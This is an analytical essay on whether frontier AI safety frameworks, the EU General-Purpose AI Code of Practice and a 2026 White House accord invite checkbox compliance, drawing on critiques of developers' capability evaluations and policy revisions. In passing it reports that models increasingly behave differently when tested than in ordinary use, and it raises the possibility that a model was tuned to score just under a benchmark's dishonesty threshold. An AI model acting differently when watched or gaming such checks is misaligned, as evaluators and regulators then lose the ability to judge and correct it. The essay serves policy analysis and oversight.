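# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks and codes of practice invite checkbox compliance

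## What the frameworks and codes ask of developers

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out which severe risks it looks for, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do if the test results are bad. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023. The European Union and several US states have since based rules on them, and Zhu (2026) observes in *Silent Revision* that regulators, auditors and the public now turn to the text of a framework to learn what a developer has promised.

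Critics say this arrangement rewards developers for producing the required documents even if nobody finds out what could go wrong with a model. Whether the critics are right depends heavily on what the documents are for.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will not proceed until certain protections are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one promise of this kind, about a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. METR, a research organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all but Cohere's cover that case in some form.

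Developers begin by describing how a model could lead to a particular harm, which they call threat modeling. For example, few people now have the expertise to make a weapon that could start a pandemic, but a language model that answers questions at each stage of the work might substitute for that expertise and allow many more people to attempt it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two approaches. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute, or start from what models can do and ask where that might lead. Most frameworks cover only a few dangers, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and models that act on their own in harmful ways.

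The next element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. In the Carnegie example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Actual frameworks set similar thresholds in similarly imprecise terms. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's framework, as it stood in December 2025, had four levels, the lowest for a model that offers nothing beyond public information. Few developers quantify their thresholds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)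 contrasts the frameworks on this point with risk management in aviation and nuclear power, where explicit quantitative thresholds are normal.

The developer then tests the model. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant training the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They may set laboratory tasks that copy the hardest parts of the work with a harmless organism or, at far lower cost, ask the model biology and chemistry questions. When the Carnegie Endowment published its primer in 2024, testers usually used simple tests of the cheaper kind.

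Answering exam questions is much easier than coaching a stranger through a weapons project, so a model that fails a question set probably could not do the coaching. Passing does not show that the model could do it, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that it couldn't. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers reached this point in 2025. Their tests could no longer rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices, and they added safeguards as a precaution.

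A model can look weaker than it is when testers prompt it clumsily or give it no tools, so serious testing includes capability elicitation, a deliberate effort to get the model's best performance. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes any reassuring result harder to trust.

Last, the developer applies safeguards or holds back. Under the Carnegie promise, it may release the model only in a way that would reliably keep a determined user from getting weapons advice out of it. The developer can test this by bringing in a red team, people who attack the safeguards on purpose. It must also keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model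 refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

The Frontier Model Forum separates the threshold at which a capability becomes worrying from the threshold for deciding that a model, with its safeguards on, is fit to release. Developers tend to define the release threshold more loosely. OpenAI's standard, for instance, is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the two thresholds through measurement, an approach borrowed from older high-risk industries. A developer would first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then choose a measurable sign of danger and set in advance how well the safeguards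 must perform once that sign reaches a given level.

Not every framework contains the whole scheme. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven committed to full elicitation, without which a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

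### From company promise to public rule

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals, which was consulting with several parties about such policies. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes its most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling or delay releasing models whenever the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain. Besides the limits, tests, protections and readiness to pause described above, METR wanted accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to verify that the developer keeps to its policy and to notice when the policy changes. In an edit that October, METR clarified that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and had meant these policies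 as a first step for companies, not a design for lawmakers.

OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind had one by September 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks and, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. Four more companies joined later.

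Twelve of those twenty have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted twelve in its December 2025 comparison, and Zhu counted the same number in September 2026. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no such framework, including Mistral and Zhipu; IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Developers keep revising the frameworks they have published, and Anthropic is on its ninth version.

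Several legal regimes now rely on these documents. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, though how much a provider proves by following it is a separate question. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also build on developers' written frameworks.

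The Code borrows quite directly from the company documents. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories, the providers that have signed the Code, to keep a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers correspond to the capability thresholds in the company documents, but the Code makes them an obligation. The signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report, which covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards and explains why the signatory judges the risks acceptable.

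### Process evidence, product evidence and the empty checkbox

Two kinds of evidence can help show whether a developer has kept its promise. Process evidence shows that the developer carried out the prescribed steps. In the weapons case, it might be a dated record that the tests ran before release, the names of the biologists who reviewed them, or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Product evidence concerns the model itself, such as how much further novices got with it than without it, or how many hours a red team needed to get past its refusals. A system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model, usually contains some of both.

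Product evidence is closer to what people worry about, but it is hard to interpret by itself. A score of 40 percent on a biology test should be read differently depending on whether the testers spent weeks on elicitation or ran the test once with a default prompt, and process evidence shows which they did. The worry is about process evidence on its own, because a developer could record every step and still learn nothing about the weapons risk.

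Checkbox compliance means meeting a requirement by producing the document or completing the step it names, without learning or changing anything about the risk the requirement exists to control. Whether work fits this definition depends on what it accomplishes, regardless of how long the document is. Even a conscientious team can end up doing it. Suppose a rule requires testing models on a certain set of biology questions, and every new model now scores near the top. The team can run the test again, file the result and satisfy the rule without anyone learning anything new.

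Outsiders can't see directly whether anyone inside a company learned something. They can look for signs, and three seem useful.

One sign of checkbox compliance is a report that would read the same whatever the tests had found. For example, a developer's report on weapons risk might find that novices did no better with the model than without it. If the passages on risk and safeguards could stand unchanged had novices done far better with the model, the tests played no part in them. A reader can also compare the reports on a weak model and a much stronger one to see which conclusions are the same. Identical descriptions of method are weak evidence, since a developer may have good reason to test every model in the same way.

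Another sign is a conclusion that does not follow from the results. The question sets described earlier supply the obvious case: a report gives a near-perfect score and then concludes that the model poses little risk. A low score would have supported that conclusion. A high one leaves a gap, and the developer has to fill it with something else, perhaps a trial with novices or evidence that the safeguards hold. If the report offers nothing of the sort, the test and the verdict merely sit on the same page. (A developer that withholds its results makes this sign impossible to check, which is a separate complaint.)

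The third sign is that reviews never change the decision, so no model comes out late, restricted or with a safeguard it would not have had anyway. This sign needs the most caution, because a developer whose models all fell far short of the thresholds would properly have the same record. It starts to count as evidence once models have come near the thresholds. Even then, a company may have changed its plans before it announced them.

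These signs are this reference's own criteria and do not come from any statute or regulator. No single sign is conclusive, but a developer that showed all three over several releases would be hard to defend.

There are roughly four views on whether frameworks and codes invite checkbox compliance. Some critics call frameworks compliance theater because the companies bound by them also write them. Others say that written duties of any kind create paperwork, which only large firms can afford. Defenders of procedural duties hold that the science of AI risk is too immature for rules about outcomes, so it makes sense to require testing, documentation and reporting in the meantime. Advocates of safety cases would have developers make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use, instead of showing that they followed the steps.

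## The charge that self-written frameworks are compliance theater

A developer with a safety framework writes the standard for its own models, judges whether they meet it, and can rewrite it when compliance becomes expensive. Critics can call this compliance theater without assuming bad faith. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that commitments weaken because any company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't, however careful its staff are. The essay draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They reasoned that training runs cost billions, and that the investors and computing suppliers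 who fund them won't tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns.

Nobody outside the company has the authority to challenge it. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist whose work would resemble a treaty inspector's, but who would answer to a board and a chief executive. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and deep expertise, but it can't make an AI company submit its test results for review.

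A developer that writes its own safety framework is like a student who sets her own exam, marks it herself and may change the questions partway through. She might still learn the subject, but nobody else could tell from her grade. The evidence of a problem differs between writing the framework, judging compliance with it and revising it, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Writing the standard

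*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the most thorough attack on the standards themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, published the essay, though the three speak only for themselves. They reviewed five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and concluded that the developers write about risk as if they understood it much better than they do.

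Collman and colleagues argue that a developer whose threat modeling and tests all go well has still dealt only with the dangers on its own list. The public bears the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody thought of, dangerous abilities the tests failed to detect, and safeguards that didn't hold. They want developers to estimate how likely each of these is, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and stop if it is too high. None of the five frameworks contained a process for estimating probabilities.

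Collman and colleagues compare the situation to walking through a minefield, where you need to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and have some way to survive the ones you still can't detect. Most frameworks include measures to avoid detectable risks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind get some credit for research that improves detection, but Collman and colleagues find almost no allowance for what the developers will miss. Older industries do make that allowance. Oil companies, for example, investigate near misses partly to document risks that nobody had formally recognized, which managers must then either accept in writing or plan for.

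Persuasion is their best example. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the ability was not yet well enough understood. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unexamined carried substantial risk. These two positions are hard to reconcile. Anthropic could have justified the omission by arguing that the chance of a catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated figure, but a lack of understanding gives no basis for such a figure.

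Collman and colleagues also object to small wording choices. Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, but it could only have meant models it had assessed as posing them. The difference matters because a safeguard that depends on test results never takes effect if the tests fail to reveal a dangerous ability.

The charge is that the frameworks rest on a confidence the developers haven't earned, which seems right for the versions reviewed. It is less clear that stating probabilities would prevent compliance theater. A company could write "0.1 percent" as easily as it now writes "appropriate," and outsiders would struggle to prove the figure wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that arguments over the numbers are much of the point, since critics could then see what the company believes and dispute it. That would be a gain only if the company also showed how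 it got the number, which they ask for too.

An overconfident standard also differs from an empty one. Engineers might sincerely follow a framework with large gaps, learn a great deal from the tests and change their plans. They would still miss whatever the framework left out, but their work wouldn't be checkbox compliance. Collman and colleagues suspect that competitive pressure explains the gaps, but concede that they can only guess how much honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism each contributed.

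### Grading the result

Even a good standard does little if the developer grades its own work generously. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their tests for dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong results and concluded that the models were safe enough, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

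OpenAI's report on its model o3 gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, meaning that it could soon no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or beat them by a wide margin. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed its "High" threshold. It did not explain why these scores put o3 just below the threshold, or what scores would have put it above.

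OpenAI may have been right, since a model can beat experts on such questions and still fail to coach a novice. But a reader of the report can't tell whether OpenAI relied on that difference or had any evidence of how large it was. The verdict doesn't follow from the results, which is one of the signs of checkbox compliance set out earlier.

Stein-Perlman found a more awkward case at Anthropic. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that they were below the threshold without mentioning its earlier warning.

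He also suspects that the scores are too low because companies don't try hard enough to elicit their models' full capabilities. After Meta tested a model for cyberattack skills, other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta had been wrong about why. When Google DeepMind recalculated one result to allow the model several attempts at each task, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

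Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, since companies publish too little for a systematic check. He also acknowledges that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest its conclusion was correct. His review shows that reports with poorly explained conclusions were common at three leading companies in mid-2025, but it can't show that the people who wrote them learned nothing from the tests.

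At least one company has since changed its claim about biological risk. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that its quick tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. It supported a longer laboratory trial to get more evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. That concession is at least part of what Stein-Perlman had asked for.

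Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) goes further and requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the evidence for every threat the company assesses, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. This also addresses some of the MIRI critique, although the policy doesn't require a probability.

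Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers an exceptionally capable model and withholds information that a safety researcher would need. It also calls for a third-party review about once a year, but that review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." It could therefore find that Anthropic had followed every step even if the company had badly misjudged the risk.

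### Rewriting the promise

Version 3.0 is better known for what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how an exception that was in the promise from the start grew wider. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to bring on a global catastrophe. From 2024, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed or was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. That is a much more ordinary event, given how close together the leading companies are.

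Anthropic also loosened other parts of its framework. In 2024 it replaced fixed numbers for testing with more general requirements and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had crowded out better testing. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards for dangerous models, it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, which employee theft would hardly affect. That may be correct, but a company that wanted to pass its own test would have made the same change at the same time.

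Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic has also replaced its old threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which it grades its own progress but which it does not treat as hard commitments.

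Anthropic's framework can still require it to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

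The main reason the company gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, Futurism reported. Anthropic adds that ambiguous test results are a poor basis for asking governments to act, that the political climate has turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It writes that it could have defined the next levels of safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

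Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, gives a more revealing reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, at great cost to the business, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. He also argues that strict promises can produce checkbox compliance, because people who must carry out a safeguard they find unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose.

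Critics answered that a company hasn't made a promise if it can change it whenever it likes. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that no one could ever really tell from the old policy when Anthropic would pause, because that depended on an unwritten condition, that its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. The same critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others accepted that policies change but thought that removing the if-then promise was different from adjusting the safeguards, because people had relied on that promise when choosing jobs. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, had written about escape clauses from the beginning, and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

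I think the critics are right about the promise. Outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that lapses when it becomes burdensome, and Karnofsky himself doubts that any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. But the charge of theater would fit better if Anthropic had kept the promise and quietly found that no model ever triggered it, whereas it dropped the promise openly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, dislikes the change and thinks that only "statements of intent" remain, but he still considers it better than pretending. Williams and Freund, who already doubted that Anthropic would pause, also prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow, though they worry that other developers will weaken their promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

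The episode also shows a problem with making self-written rules stricter. The more a company stands to lose from a failed test, the stronger its reasons to find that the model passed. If a failed test has no consequences, the company can report it honestly but doesn't have to act on it. Someone outside the company could grade the tests instead, and Anthropic says in version 3.0 that outside bodies should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate, ideally for every frontier developer.

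Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### The Midas Project's cases

Gallagher's survey sorts the failures that the Midas Project has found into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. It covers four companies and does not count the times a company followed its framework.

Gallagher classes two cases as evasion: OpenAI's disputed reading of its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and a release by Google. On 12 February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think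 ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the evaluations of that model applied, and that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher reasonably infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

xAI is the example of ignoring the rules. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent, just under the limit.

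The main example of a company changing the rules is Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, leaving its more detailed policy voluntary.

These failures don't all support the charge of theater. xAI openly broke its rule rather than complying superficially, and Anthropic removed a requirement. Google's first answer is the closest to checkbox compliance as defined here because, if Gallagher is right, the company offered an evaluation of one model as evidence about another. The 49 percent score might also be an example if xAI trained the model to get below the threshold without making it more honest in general, but the score alone can't show that.

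Gallagher thinks the cases show that an outside audit wouldn't be enough. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its thinner document would probably find full compliance, since the company wrote its requirements to be easy to meet. Public companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors hold them to, and Gallagher wants a similar separation for AI.

### Evidence that could settle it

A company that writes its own safety framework has an opportunity for compliance theater and, when a release is worth billions, a motive. This is good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show whether a given company learned anything from its tests or changed anything because of them.

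There is some evidence that Anthropic's old policy changed what the company did. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be much easier to trick into giving weapons advice without it. Researchers prioritized the filters that block such advice largely because of pressure from the policy, and many departments then had to cooperate to make the filters work. When someone proposed weakening them, colleagues would object that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Karnofsky worked for the company and helped to run the policy, so he isn't neutral, and he isn't sure that the result was worth the effort. Still, a purely theatrical policy wouldn't have required so much work from so many busy people.

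Company records could be better evidence than the published documents. Before testing a model, a developer could write down which results would make it delay the release or add a safeguard. If dated records showed that it followed this plan after a bad result, the charge of compliance theater would fail for that release. The charge would be very hard to rebut if the records showed that managers had fixed the launch date and the wording of the verdict before the results came in. Stein-Perlman wants companies to publish what would change their minds, which he thinks should be easy.

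Outsiders could also repeat a random sample of company tests with better elicitation. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. If nearly all of the errors made models look safer, that would suggest a bias, though weak elicitation lowers scores even when nobody intends it. Researchers could also check whether companies loosen a rule mostly in the months before a model would have triggered it, and how often they tighten one in the same circumstances. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for many of its revisions, so much of this work is already feasible for that company.

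None of these checks would show that self-authorship is the cause. That would require comparing developers who follow their own rules with developers who follow rules written by someone else. Karnofsky's point about staff who satisfy the letter of a requirement they find unreasonable applies to a regulator's rules as much as to a company's, and perhaps more, because the staff had no say in the regulator's rules.

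## The charge that written duties breed paperwork and favor large firms

Other critics care less about whether the companies are sincere. They expect any duty spelled out in a law or code to produce paperwork, which would benefit large developers because smaller rivals can't afford it. If they are right, having someone other than the companies write the rules, as Gallagher wants, could make things worse.

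### Fixed costs

A developer that must publish a safety framework needs people to write it, lawyers to check it, biologists to design tests for bioweapons risk and someone to answer the regulator. It needs most of them whether it has fifty employees or five thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that they cost $10 million a year. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

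The critics add that rules tend to follow what the leading developers already do. Those developers can then comply by filing documents they would have produced anyway, without learning or changing anything, while a smaller firm has to start from scratch. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, calls the leading companies' campaign for safety rules regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat," according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

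Large developers offer to help write the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). That August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to discuss the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. This doesn't prove that the large developers are seeking an advantage over smaller firms, since a company sincerely afraid of its own models would also propose rules and base them on what it knew how to do.

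The argument has two weak points: AI Central gives no figures for compliance costs, and not all of those costs are fixed. Writing a framework takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, but the cost of monitoring users for weapons questions grows with the number of users. The argument is therefore stronger against duties to produce documents than against duties to maintain safeguards.

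Rules based on common practice would also require changes from some large companies. Several of the frameworks that METR compared lacked a commitment to full elicitation or conditions for halting development, so a law requiring both would have forced those developers to revise their frameworks.

### Meta, the European companies and the Code

The best-known objection to the Code came from one of the largest companies it covers. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act." Kroet (2025) noted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Meta had already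 complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose models stifled innovation.

Kaplan also pointed to a letter in which more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock," as LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice* reported. Catenaa's *Meta Won't Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) lists the chip-equipment maker ASML and the aircraft maker Airbus among the signatories. Several European AI companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission declined, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported, and OpenAI said it would sign the Code.

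These complaints give the incumbency argument only limited support. Meta can afford a compliance department, and its stated objections were to legal risk and overreach. If the Code only restated what large developers already did, Meta would have had little reason to call it overreach. ASML and Airbus are also large, and they are better known for buying AI than for building frontier models. Mistral is the closest to the smaller rival the critics have in mind.

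The Safety and Security chapter doesn't apply to most small firms, so they have no reason to complain about it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't.

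The final training run for a model at the threshold would cost roughly $14 million in chip time, before salaries, data and failed experiments. This assumes a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours, at two dollars an hour. A startup that adapts someone else's model for hospitals will normally fall far below the threshold. California's SB 53 protects small developers more directly, by applying its framework duty only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

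The fixed-cost argument does apply to a developer just above the EU threshold. If compliance cost it $10 million a year, as in the invented example, it would spend nearly as much on compliance as on the training run. The threshold will also cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it. The Act calls for simplified ways for small firms to comply, and the Code lets smaller signatories ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluation. This support may make an evaluation cheaper, but the developer still needs staff who understand the results.

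### The White House accord

In the United States, the companies and the administration tried to avoid codified duties altogether. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. He discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Meta had refused to sign Europe's Code fourteen months earlier.

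The accord is one page long and sets out what its text calls "four layers of controls and audits." Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the wording:

- Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
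- An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are "operating as intended."
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

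The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

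In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator explains why the accord's wording is weak. The writer worked at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The writer says a government lawyer would strike out both words at once because nobody could prove a company had broken such a promise. The accord ends with a firmer line, that the companies "are committed to doing this," but "this" still refers to controls that each company designs for itself.

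AI Central complains that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord required nothing new. It also argues that if Congress later codifies the same controls, the six companies will have written the law and complied with it in advance, while smaller developers and makers of open-weight models pay to catch up. That danger would be real if lawmakers copied the accord without a size threshold, because a lab with thirty employees would then need an internal control team, an auditor and a committee of independent directors.

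But AI Central understates how much the companies still had to do. In October, their spokespeople told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators. AI Central also notes that both companies had spent September asking for stronger oversight than they got. It treats those demands and their signing of a weak pact as parts of one strategy. That theory is hard to test because it fits both actions so easily.

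The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord. Ordinary regulation tells companies in advance how to be safe, which can hold back innovation when the technology is changing quickly. Under the accord, companies can change their controls as models change and choose auditors who don't need a government license. Because the promises are public, Cato argues, the FTC could punish a company that broke them. If something went wrong, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an unforeseeable accident.

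Cato has reservations about the accord. Smaller firms had no say in standards that may eventually govern them, and a new frontier developer could decline to join. Nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust," whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or what penalties the government may impose. Cato worries that this gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. So an accord without detailed duties may spare companies some paperwork, but it can also leave them unsure what officials will penalize.

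The auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, so Cato also overstates the audit requirement when it says that companies must show their processes are sound. A company with badly chosen controls could pass if it operated them faithfully, because the audit would establish that the company did what it planned without testing whether the plan would control the risk.

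### What followed the signing

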